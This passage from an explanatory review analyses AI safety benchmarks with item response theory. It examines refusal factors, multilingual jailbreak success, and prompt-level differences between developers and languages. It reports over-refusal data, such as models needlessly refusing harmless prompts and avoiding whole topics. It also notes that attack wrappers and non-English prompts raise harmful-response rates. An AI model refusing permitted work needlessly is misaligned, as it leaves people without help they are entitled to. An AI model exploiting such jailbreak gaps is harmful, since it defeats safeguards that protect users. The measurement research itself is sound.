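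Spagliardi and colleagues' scale has a different zero point again. A standard normal distribution would put only about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 67 of the 77 models had abilities of 1.19 or higher on the Anthropic dialogues. This is probably because the fit uses priors that pull both abilities and difficulties towards zero. With 1,000 prompts and only 77 models, moving the models up and leaving the prompts near zero fits the priors better than moving the prompts down and leaving the models near zero. An ability of 1.19 in this study therefore has a different reference point from an ability of 1.19 in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study.

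### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Correlations don't change when a scale shifts or stretches, so separately fitted abilities can still show whether the same models do well on different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined this for the 134 models with a valid score on every usable prompt. Each model had eight abilities, one per benchmark. They used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between these abilities.

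One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. These are shares of the variance in a table of eight abilities for each of 134 models, not in the hundreds of thousands of individual responses.

| Factor | Benchmark | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned language model |
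| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Automatic comparison with reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Search for set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three. Model abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models similarly. This correlation doesn't show whether HarmBench's categories all measure this one tendency.

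The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. One statistical test supported three, and a variant supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted item response models with one to four dimensions directly to the responses. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood for new models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but the BIC was best with two. They regard "at least two" as the firm conclusion and describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

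The choice of benchmarks also affects which dimensions an analysis finds. Ai2 found two main ones, safety and general reasoning, but a reasoning dimension was to be expected because the analysis included six reasoning benchmarks.

### Whether the scoring method created a factor

In the table of factors, all four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as judges, both in the contextual harm group search for set phrases, and neither of the truthfulness benchmarks uses either method. The groups may therefore partly reflect how each benchmark scores responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test this inference, but the factor analysis alone can't rule it out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting among the irrelevant influences that such an analysis can pick up.

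*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that a phrase search can miss refusals in unusual words and can mistake a compliant answer containing a stock phrase for a refusal. A model that usually opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" would get credit for its refusals on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, while a model that declines in its own words would lose credit on both. The models' estimated abilities on the two benchmarks would then rise and fall together, whatever the topic.

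The content of the benchmarks gives little reason to group them. AdvBench consists of blunt commands with little context. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2,306 harmful health requests into 31,920 harmless prompts that resemble them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 prompts but did not say whether they were harmless or harmful. If they were harmless and a refusal was scored as one, the factor might be a tendency to refuse in stock phrases.

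AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't have the strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard that the refusal benchmarks have, which is a reason to treat contextual harm as distinct. But language models score the responses in OR-Bench-Hard and all the refusal benchmarks, so this difference could also come from the scoring. The contextual harm factor essentially depends on a single correlation of 0.58 between two benchmarks.

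Scoring the existing AdvBench responses again with the judge used for HarmBench would test this directly. If AdvBench then moved into the refusal group, the phrase search would be the likely reason it had been outside that group. The team has released its data, so this wouldn't require new testing.

Differences in scoring could also make harm categories appear to measure separate abilities. HarmBench originally scored copyright differently from its other categories, so an analyst who found a separate "copyright ability" would have to check whether the scoring had produced it.

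### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

OR-Bench-Hard is at the opposite end of refusal strictness from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and its correlations with them range from −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The original *OR-Bench* (2024) found the same pattern across 32 models. Zhang and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.878 between a model's safety score and its rate of needless refusals.

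Averaging scores from a benchmark that rewards refusal and one that penalizes it can hide differences between models. A model that refuses everything does well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and its average may match that of a model that does moderately well on both.

Other studies have found no such trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between needless refusals and harmful responses. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a corresponding correlation of −0.10 across 72 models, also close to zero.

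Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. The original *OR-Bench* result compares how often models block toxic prompts with how often they reject harmless ones, and a general readiness to refuse raises both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful content, so a model could pass by answering a toxic prompt harmlessly. Several of the models they tested also gave almost no harmful responses, which left little variation to correlate. Their two judges agreed well on needless refusals but much less on harmful responses, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

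Models can avoid the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and responding harmfully to toxic ones. In the same study, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and responded harmfully to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% and responded harmfully to 11.7%. *BioTIER* (2026) also describes a training method that reduced needless refusals without making models less safe.

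A low attack success rate in one harm category can mean that a model recognises harmful requests on that topic, or that it avoids the topic. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such avoidance varies by topic. On their hardest harmless prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74% of those related to biological and chemical harm and 23% of those related to medical advice. For Mistral Medium 3.1, the figures were 26% and 78%. They detected refusals by searching for keywords, so differences in phrasing may account for some of the contrast. Analysts need harmless prompts on the same topics to tell recognition from avoidance, however well they calibrate the difficulty of the harmful ones.

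## Whether HarmBench's categories measure one tendency to refuse

Prompt difficulties from two harm categories are on the same scale only if responses in both depend on the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed at least two abilities to account for eight benchmarks, but the categories within a single benchmark might still share one. In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues published an audit of HarmBench that tested whether its categories do.

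The two-parameter model gives each AI model a single ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that an AI model with a higher ability therefore has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. Under this assumption, a chatbot that is safer than another on cybercrime prompts must also be safer on harassment prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* describes a counterexample in which one AI model beats another on mathematics but loses to it on coding. Adjusting the questions' difficulties can't make the two-parameter model fit this case, because each question's difficulty is the same for both AI models.

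If two categories need separate abilities, their difficulty scales are no more comparable than those of two separately fitted benchmarks. According to *Item Response Theory* by Chen, Li and colleagues, analysts typically set the mean of each ability to 0 and its variance to 1, regardless of how safe the average model is in that category. So a cybercrime prompt and a harassment prompt may not be equally hard even if both have a difficulty of 1.

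### The data behind the audit

Stewart and colleagues used the HELM Safety results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded every response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted only a perfect score from both as a pass. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *HELM Safety* that they chose these judges partly because other candidates refused to grade some harmful text. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of the responses.

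HarmBench scores vary enough to compare models. In November 2025, they ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5 among the six models in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.66. Models with such similar scores might fail on the same prompts or on largely different ones, and only prompt-by-prompt results can show which.

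The audit covers only plain requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, HELM sends each request directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wrapped it in one of 16 attack methods. Resisting attacks may be a separate ability from refusing plain requests. When Kaiyom and colleagues sent plain requests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and GPT-4o mini 0.85. With an automated attack added, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.60 and GPT-4o mini to 0.77, which reversed their order. The audit's models are also fairly old, with the newest dating from late 2025.

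### How a model with several abilities works

A multidimensional item response model gives each AI model more than one ability. With two, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ set how strongly the prompt depends on each, and d is higher for easier prompts. If a prompt has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, a model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −2 has a 50% chance of answering it safely, because its strength on the first ability offsets its weakness on the second. If a₂ is zero, the second ability has no effect and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model, with difficulty −d/a₁.

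Researchers can fit such a model in two ways. In an exploratory fit, every prompt may depend on every ability, and software estimates which prompts depend on which abilities. In a confirmatory fit, the researchers decide this beforehand. The abilities found by an exploratory fit are harder to interpret, because an analyst can rotate them, like the axes of a graph, without changing any prediction.

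Stewart and colleagues tried both. For the confirmatory fits, they grouped the prompts once by form (direct requests, contextual requests and copyright requests) and once by HarmBench's seven harm categories. They let the abilities correlate, so a model that did well in one group could also tend to do well in the others.

To compare the fits, they hid a random 20% of the responses, fitted each model to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden ones, repeating this with five random splits. The hidden responses were scattered across the grid, so the test measured how well a model could fill gaps in the results of known AI models on known prompts. It did not test predictions for new AI models.

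The main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better. The loss is 0.11 when the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gave 10%. A model that gave every response a 67% probability of being safe, matching the overall share of safe responses, would have a log-loss of about 0.63.

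### One ability against several

| Fitted model | Abilities | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One-parameter (Rasch) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| One-parameter, by form of request | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by form of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
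| Two-parameter, by harm category | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The last column converts each log-loss back into a probability (a geometric mean). The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing for each prompt.

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 is probably so large because the fit that produced the 0.470 failed. Rasch's model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match the visible responses at least as closely, but this one matched them much less closely. Without the penalty for extra parameters, the published AIC figures imply a misfit of about 24,050 for the two-parameter model and 16,200 for Rasch's. The estimation program seems to have settled on a poor solution despite twenty attempts per split.

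Stewart and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on that number, because their main comparison uses the three-parameter model, the best one-ability model. Grouping the prompts by form reduced log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258, and the improvement was between 0.060 and 0.067 in all five splits. Comparing two Rasch models that differ only in the number of abilities gives almost the same improvement (0.330 to 0.263). These results are good evidence that one ability is not enough for the full set of prompts.

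Rasch's model, with a single ability, still achieves about four fifths of the total improvement from 0.63 to 0.258. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted Rasch's model to the same HELM release, and its predictions for hidden responses had an AUC of 0.924. This means the fitted model would rate a random passed response as more likely to pass than a random failed one about 92% of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from estimating how hard each prompt is, so it doesn't prove that there is a single ability. But it is high enough that an analyst could easily see no reason to try another model.

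The number of abilities remains uncertain. Adding abilities beyond the second hardly improved the exploratory fits, and all of them predicted worse than the fits that used groupings researchers had chosen in advance, probably because the exploratory fits had more parameters to estimate from only 81 models. The exploratory fit with two abilities has 1,754 parameters, while the fit with three abilities by form has 1,039.

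### Why copyright stands apart

In the three-ability fit, abilities on direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785. Copyright ability correlated less strongly with both, at 0.451 for direct requests and 0.603 for contextual ones. If abilities are normally distributed, these correlations imply how often two randomly chosen models would change places:

| Abilities compared | Correlation | Chance that the safer model on one is less safe on the other |
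|---|---|---|
| Direct and contextual requests | 0.785 | 21% |
| Contextual and copyright requests | 0.603 | 29% |
| Direct and copyright requests | 0.451 | 35% |

The chance would be 50% if the abilities were unrelated and zero if they were identical. The seven-ability fit showed a similar pattern. Copyright's correlations with the other six categories ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, while correlations among those six were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85.

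Stewart and colleagues attribute copyright's separation from the other categories to memorization, which is also the likely reason larger models did worse on copyright prompts in the original HarmBench study. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a similar problem with a coding benchmark, on which models score well because they have memorized the solutions. On HarmBench, memorized text can instead lower a model's score.

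The explanation is plausible, but the audit did not measure what each model had memorized. Developers may also differ in how strictly they treat copyright. For open-weight models, researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a version without safety training can continue each text. If copyright scores still differed widely among models that had memorized the same texts, memorization could not fully explain the differences.

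Copyright could also have been the only reason that HarmBench needed more than one ability. To check, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts and compared a two-parameter model with one ability against one with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, and the model with two abilities did better in all five splits. (The one-ability model's respectable 0.293 is another sign that something went wrong in the fit that scored 0.470.)

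The improvement is consistent but small, raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. This is less than a quarter of the gain from separating all three forms in Rasch's model, although the two comparisons use different prompts and formulas. Most of the evidence against a single ability therefore seems to come from the copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues add that better prediction does not by itself show that direct and contextual requests measure two distinct tendencies.

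Fonseca Rivera and colleagues appear to have left copyright requests out of their study. They kept 296 HarmBench prompts, 196 of them direct requests, which is about what remains without the copyright set. If so, their correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is evidence only about refusing other kinds of requests.

Two related abilities can produce the same correlations as one general ability combined with a specific one for each group of prompts, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains. HarmBench's results are therefore compatible with a general tendency to refuse across every category, as long as something else also affects the responses. On a different dataset, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension was enough.

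### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models prompt by prompt

The audit's second test checks whether a prompt is equally hard for different developers' models. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups that remains after matching their members on ability. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* gives the example of a mathematics question that requires advanced reading. Students who are still learning the language may do worse on it than fluent students who are equally good at mathematics. The question partly measures reading, and *Differential Item Functioning* lists an unintended second ability of this kind as one cause of group differences.

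Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and, for each prompt, compared the two developers within each band. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models in a band that pass and fail the prompt, C and D are the same numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total of all four. Suppose a band contains eight OpenAI models, six of which pass, and four Anthropic models, one of which passes. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 9. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were equal. If one more Anthropic model had passed, the ratio would have been 3, so a single model can change the result a lot in groups this small.

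With 398 prompts, some will show a large ratio by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme result in each set. They flagged a prompt only if its result was more extreme than 95% of these recorded results. They also reported a looser cutoff, set separately for each prompt, which about 5% of prompts should exceed by chance.

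| Ability used to match the models | Prompts | Flagged, strict cutoff | Flagged, looser cutoff | Expected by chance, looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all prompts | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Direct requests only | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
| Contextual requests only | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright requests only | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The analysis flagged 13 prompts when it matched models on a single score, but only one when it used a separate score for each form of request. A second statistical method flagged 17 prompts with the single score and two with the separate scores. Matching within harm categories had a similar effect, leaving two flagged prompts, both about cybercrime. One would expect these drops if the single score had mixed several abilities and matched models that were not really alike.

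Stewart and colleagues warn against concluding that developers make no difference within a form or category. The ability estimates come from the same prompts that the test examines, so they can already reflect a real difference between developers. For example, if Anthropic's models were better at refusing contextual requests, they would get higher contextual scores. The test would then compare them with OpenAI models that had equally high scores, and the results would not show the advantage.

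With the looser cutoff, using separate scores reduces the number of flagged prompts from 94 to 50, still more than twice the 20 expected by chance. Almost all the excess is among direct and contextual requests. Some of it may come from closely related models, because the Anthropic group includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without extended reasoning, and such pairs tend to make the same mistakes. The 13 flags under a single score may also be unreliable if the matching relied on the two-parameter fit that seems to have failed.

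Groups of models can differ in average safety without showing DIF. Open-weight models were less safe overall, with a mean pass rate of 0.507, compared with 0.776 for models available only through their developers. But no prompt met the strict cutoff for DIF in that comparison, so there was no clear sign that particular prompts were unusually hard for the open-weight models after matching.

Exam designers usually rewrite or remove a question that shows differential item functioning (DIF). Doing the same on a safety benchmark could hide a real difference between developers' models. For example, a prompt may be flagged because one developer has trained its models to refuse a particular kind of cybercrime request and another has not. That prompt would still be a poor anchor for comparing the two developers, because its difficulty depends on whose models are answering.

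### What this means for comparing harm categories

A model with three abilities, one for each form of request, predicted responses almost as well as a model with seven, one for each harm category (log-loss of 0.258 against 0.255). Both models treat copyright as a separate group, so they differ only in how they divide the other 298 prompts. The form-based model divides them into direct and contextual requests, and the category-based model divides them into six topics. The form-based model had the better AIC (13,707 against 13,961).

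An apparent weakness in one category may therefore be a weakness on contextual requests, whose share varies by category. Stewart and colleagues fitted the two groupings separately, so their results don't show how much topic matters once form is fixed. A model that includes both form and topic could address this for the other six categories but not for copyright, because all copyright prompts have the same form.

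A single scale for the six categories other than copyright would be good enough for a rough ranking of models but could miss the uneven profiles that a category comparison is meant to find. The correlations between these categories are mostly 0.65 to 0.85, so a model's standing can still differ a lot from one category to another. With a correlation of 0.75 and normally distributed abilities, a model that is exactly average in one category has a 95% chance of being within about 1.3 standard deviations of the average in another, which means it could be well above or well below average there.

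A one-ability model also cannot represent a weakness in a particular category, because it gives each AI model the same ability in every category. It therefore attributes any gap between cybercrime and harassment results to the prompts or to chance. A model with separate abilities allows for a real weakness, but an analyst still needs an anchor to connect the two scales.

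## Anchor prompts in a safety study of ten languages

A translated benchmark is a natural source of anchors because it contains the same requests in every language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues used 40 translated prompts as anchors to estimate how much the model, the language and the individual prompt each contribute to harmful responses.

The 2026 study took its prompts from MultiJail, a dataset that Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Native speakers translated the dataset's 315 English requests, which cover 18 harm categories, into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The study sent all 3,150 versions to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran at four levels of randomness, which made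 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored them from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (direct help with the harm), and scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. Two of the researchers checked 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them.

### The terms of the model

The formula adds three terms to the two-parameter model:

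P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's base safety ability |
| δ | The model's shift in ability in this language |
| b | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The general difficulty of this language |
| τ | The prompt's own gap in this language, beyond its English difficulty and the language's general difficulty |

As before, *a* is the prompt's discrimination. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there and the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

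Suppose a model has a base ability of 1, and a prompt has an English difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1. In English, ability exceeds difficulty by 2 logits, so the chance of a safe response is 88%. In Swahili, suppose the model's shift lowers its ability by 0.3, while the language adds 0.2 to the prompt's difficulty and the prompt's gap adds 0.5. Ability then exceeds difficulty by 1 logit, and the chance of a safe response falls to 73%. If a bad translation raised the gap to 3, the chance would fall to 18%.

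The prompt's gap is differential item functioning, with languages in place of developers.

Responses alone can't separate a language's general difficulty from each prompt's gap in that language. If Swahili's general difficulty were half a logit higher and every prompt's Swahili gap half a logit lower, all the probabilities would stay the same. Anchor prompts make it possible to separate the two. If 40 prompts have gaps close to zero, any change in their difficulty between English and Swahili must come from the language as a whole.

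However, the responses determine only the difference δ − γ, and how it is split between the two terms depends on the priors. An analyst can therefore say that a model is less safe in Swahili than in English on these prompts, but not whether this is because Swahili is "harder" or because all the models are weaker in it.

### How the team chose 40 anchors

The researchers first dropped prompts with a safe-response rate below 5% or above 95%, because nearly unanimous responses carry little information about difficulty. This seems to have removed about half of the prompts, since a later check of the remaining candidates covers 158.

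Zhang and colleagues then compared each prompt's parameters in English with those in each other language, using a statistic called Lord's chi-squared. For difficulty alone, it is

χ² = (b_English − b_other)² / (SE_English² + SE_other²)

SE is the standard error of each estimate. A prompt with difficulties of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.2, scores 4.5. The study's version also compares discrimination. The team averaged each prompt's score over the nine languages and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages.

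A prompt can score low because it is stable or because its difficulty estimates are imprecise. With standard errors of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same prompt would score 1.1. Dropping the extreme prompts probably reduced this problem, because their difficulties are the hardest to estimate.

Choosing anchors is also circular, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing a prompt's difficulty in two languages requires a common scale, which the anchors are supposed to provide. As Strobl, Kopf and colleagues explain in *Anchor Point Selection* (2021), the usual methods get around this by assuming either that most questions are stable or that the differences cancel out. An analyst cannot test either assumption in advance on real data, or confirm afterwards that the chosen anchors were stable. The alternative is to rely on outside information, such as prior knowledge or the advice of subject experts,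 both mentioned in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*.

Stricter methods failed on the MultiJail data. One standard procedure repeatedly discards questions that behave differently between groups. It discarded every one of the filtered prompts. When it was run on the full set, the remaining anchors had such similar difficulties that the estimates of language difficulty and average prompt gap were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.943. The 40 anchors are therefore the most stable prompts available, but they cannot be assumed to work identically in all ten languages.

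A second check supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression to compare models with similar total scores, which does not require a fitted common scale. The regression flagged differences that vary with a model's overall safety in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages for each anchor, and 5.6 for each of the other candidates.

Because the anchors are imperfect, the team gave their gaps a prior concentrated tightly around zero instead of fixing them at zero, so strong evidence could still move them a little. The other 275 prompts got a horseshoe prior, which pulls most gaps towards zero but lets a few remain large, in line with the idea that translation has little or no effect on most prompts and a large effect on some. The horseshoe also reduced the correlation between language difficulty and average gap, ignoring sign, from 0.191 with an ordinary normal prior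 to 0.081. With only nine languages in the calculation, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

### English as the least safe language

English had the highest average attack success rate of the ten languages across all 61 configurations. The rate was highest in English for 22 of them: all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Grok gave harmful responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

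A single attack success rate for each model would hide this, but a separate rate for each language shows the same 22 configurations, so the fitted model adds little here. Some of the 22 are configurations of the same model. When the team kept one configuration of each model, English was the worst language for 6 of the 16 models.

Grok did worse in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali, and its failure to understand those less widely supported languages doesn't fully explain the gap. A model can look safer in a language it doesn't understand because it fails to help. An audit of Grok's responses in the four languages found incomprehension in 2.2% of them. With those cases removed, English was still at least six percentage points worse than each of the other three.

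The result held up only partly on other prompts. On XSafety, a dataset that other researchers translated mostly by machine, English was the worst language for 22 of 53 configurations. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed this pattern, and eight OpenAI ones now did. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a full set in four languages. Two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the full set than on English alone. Grok 4.3, a later model than those in the MultiJail study, scored 0.72 on both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on English and 0.53 on the full set. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so the gaps between English and the other three languages are about a third larger than the gaps between these scores. These results seem to show that English is not always the safest language, but they are weaker evidence for attributing the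 reversal to particular developers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 43% of configurations moved by ten or more places when ranked by base ability instead of overall attack success rate. Much of that movement probably occurs because base ability refers to English, where the other terms are zero, while the overall rate covers ten languages. Within any single language, rankings by ability and by attack success rate agreed closely.

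### What the prompt gaps revealed

The fitted model gives a gap for each prompt, which a table of rates does not show. Half of these gaps are larger than about 0.46 logits in either direction. At the average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of that size changes the log-odds of a safe response by 1.25, enough to lower its probability from 95% to about 84%.

Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the largest positive gaps and concluded that they cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Theft comes first, with an average gap of 4.0 logits over 18 entries. However, seven of those entries are translations of a single request about hot-wiring a car, with gaps from 5.0 to 8.6. Without them, the average for theft drops to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination and bullying. The result for weapons looks more reliable. Weapons prompts account for 16 entries with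 an average gap of 2.7, and the two in the published top 15 come from different requests. Language and harm category together explain only 8.2% of the variation in gaps, so a prompt's category is a poor guide to whether it will change in translation.

The large gaps were more useful as a list of prompts to check. Native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and the team found six severe mistranslations by looking for poor ratings among the 50 largest gaps. In Bengali, the hot-wiring request had become a question about warming a car, and illegal drugs had become medicine. The Bengali and Chinese versions of a question about drugging someone's drink left out the drug. The total for the whole dataset is probably higher, since nobody rated the other six languages in this way.

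Mistranslation doesn't explain most gaps, since translation quality accounts for about 1% of their variation. The Thai version of the hot-wiring request has a gap of 7.9 but is not among the six. Of 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps, native speakers thought 12 involved something foreign to their culture, such as American social security numbers, or a change in how threatening the request sounded. The judge may also have contributed to the gaps, because three AI judges disagreed about whether a response was safe in 17.7% of cases for the pairs with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

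A separate check found a problem that the gaps had not exposed. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless from their wording alone. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. These ratings had no significant correlation with the gaps, which is understandable, since a harmless question can be equally harmless in ten languages. Anchors can show that a prompt works the same way in two languages without showing that it belongs in a safety benchmark at all. (People did not confirm the 45 ratings, so the exact number is uncertain.)

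### Predicting responses the model has not seen

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by hiding some responses and predicting them from the rest. They measured accuracy using AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Hidden responses | Full formula | Formula without prompt gaps | Lookup of the prompt's average rate in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
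| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The full formula is clearly the best of the three at predicting randomly hidden responses, and the prompt gaps account for its lead over the simpler version. The lookup does better for an unseen model family. It predicts that the new models will respond as the other four families did to the same prompt in the same language. The formula needs an estimate of each new model's ability, which is unavailable without any responses from that family.

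The lookup fails on an unseen language because it has no rates for that language. A fairer baseline would have been the prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, but the study did not try this. The prompt gaps don't help in this case either, so the two versions of the formula do equally well.

None of these results is evidence that the anchors are right, because a scale with bad anchors could predict just as accurately.

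### Testing the anchors

The team refitted the model nine times, each time with a different reference language. Pairs of the resulting lists of the 100 largest gaps had an average overlap of 0.38 (shared entries divided by distinct entries across both lists). This corresponds to about 55 shared entries out of 100, compared with three or four expected by chance.

Changing the reference language unavoidably changes some gaps. If Swahili is the reference, the hot-wiring request has no gap in Swahili by definition, and English has a large negative one. Still, the estimates were much steadier when the reference stayed the same, and 90 of the top 100 gaps persisted when the fitting program's random starting point changed. A claim that a prompt is unusually hard in Bengali should therefore include the language of comparison.

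Broader findings changed less. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, and the rankings of models by base ability had an average correlation of 0.88. But all nine refits varied only the reference language and used the same 40 anchors, which the team had chosen by comparing each language with English. The refits therefore did not test how the choice of anchors affects the results.

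The researchers tested the anchors more directly with a simulation. They generated artificial responses with the same numbers of models, prompts and languages as the study, gave a known share of the prompts a gap, and ran their selection procedure. They then counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had a gap.

| Share of prompts with a gap | Gaps equally in both directions | Mix resembling the real estimates | All gaps in the harder direction |
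|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

Choosing prompts at random would give roughly the share in the first column. The procedure makes few mistakes when the gaps cancel out. When half the prompts become harder by the same amount, about 24 of the 40 anchors are bad, which is worse than chance. The prompts then form two equal groups whose relative difficulty has changed, and the responses can't show which group's difficulty stayed the same.

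The column that resembles the real estimates is the most relevant, but its gaps come from a model that already relied on the anchors, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a consistency check. They also consider its error rates too high, because some of the planted gaps are close to zero and do little harm. But gaps are common in the real data, and an anchor has to be stable in nine languages at once, so the rows for 40% and 50% may be closer to reality than the first two. If so, roughly 7 to 11 of the 40 anchors could have real gaps.

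### One dimension or several

Zhang and colleagues used a single base ability for all 18 harm categories because a factor analysis suggested that one dimension was enough. Their main evidence is the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, where each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in responses lies along one dimension. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail. On XSafety it was 3.31, just above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline.

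Other studies reached a different conclusion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed at least two dimensions for eight benchmarks, and Stewart and colleagues found that several abilities predicted HarmBench responses better than one, even without copyright. (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fits one ability to each benchmark but assumes this structure without testing it.)

The disagreement comes partly from the criteria. A ratio of eigenvalues shows whether one dimension dominates, while a test on hidden responses shows whether adding a second dimension improves predictions. It can do so even when the first dominates. The correlation matrix of two abilities with correlation r has eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. In HarmBench, abilities on direct and contextual requests have a correlation of 0.785, which would give a ratio of 1.785 to 0.215, or 8.3, higher than MultiJail's.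 Adding copyright as a third ability lowers the ratio to about 3.9, which would still pass. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues analysed responses instead of estimated abilities, but it shows how lenient a threshold of 3 can be.

The kinds of prompts in a dataset also limit what an analysis can find. MultiJail contains only requests that its makers considered harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also included harmless requests and questions about common false beliefs, and found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing (a correlation of 0.01). No analysis of MultiJail could have found a truthfulness dimension, because the dataset has no prompts designed to measure it.

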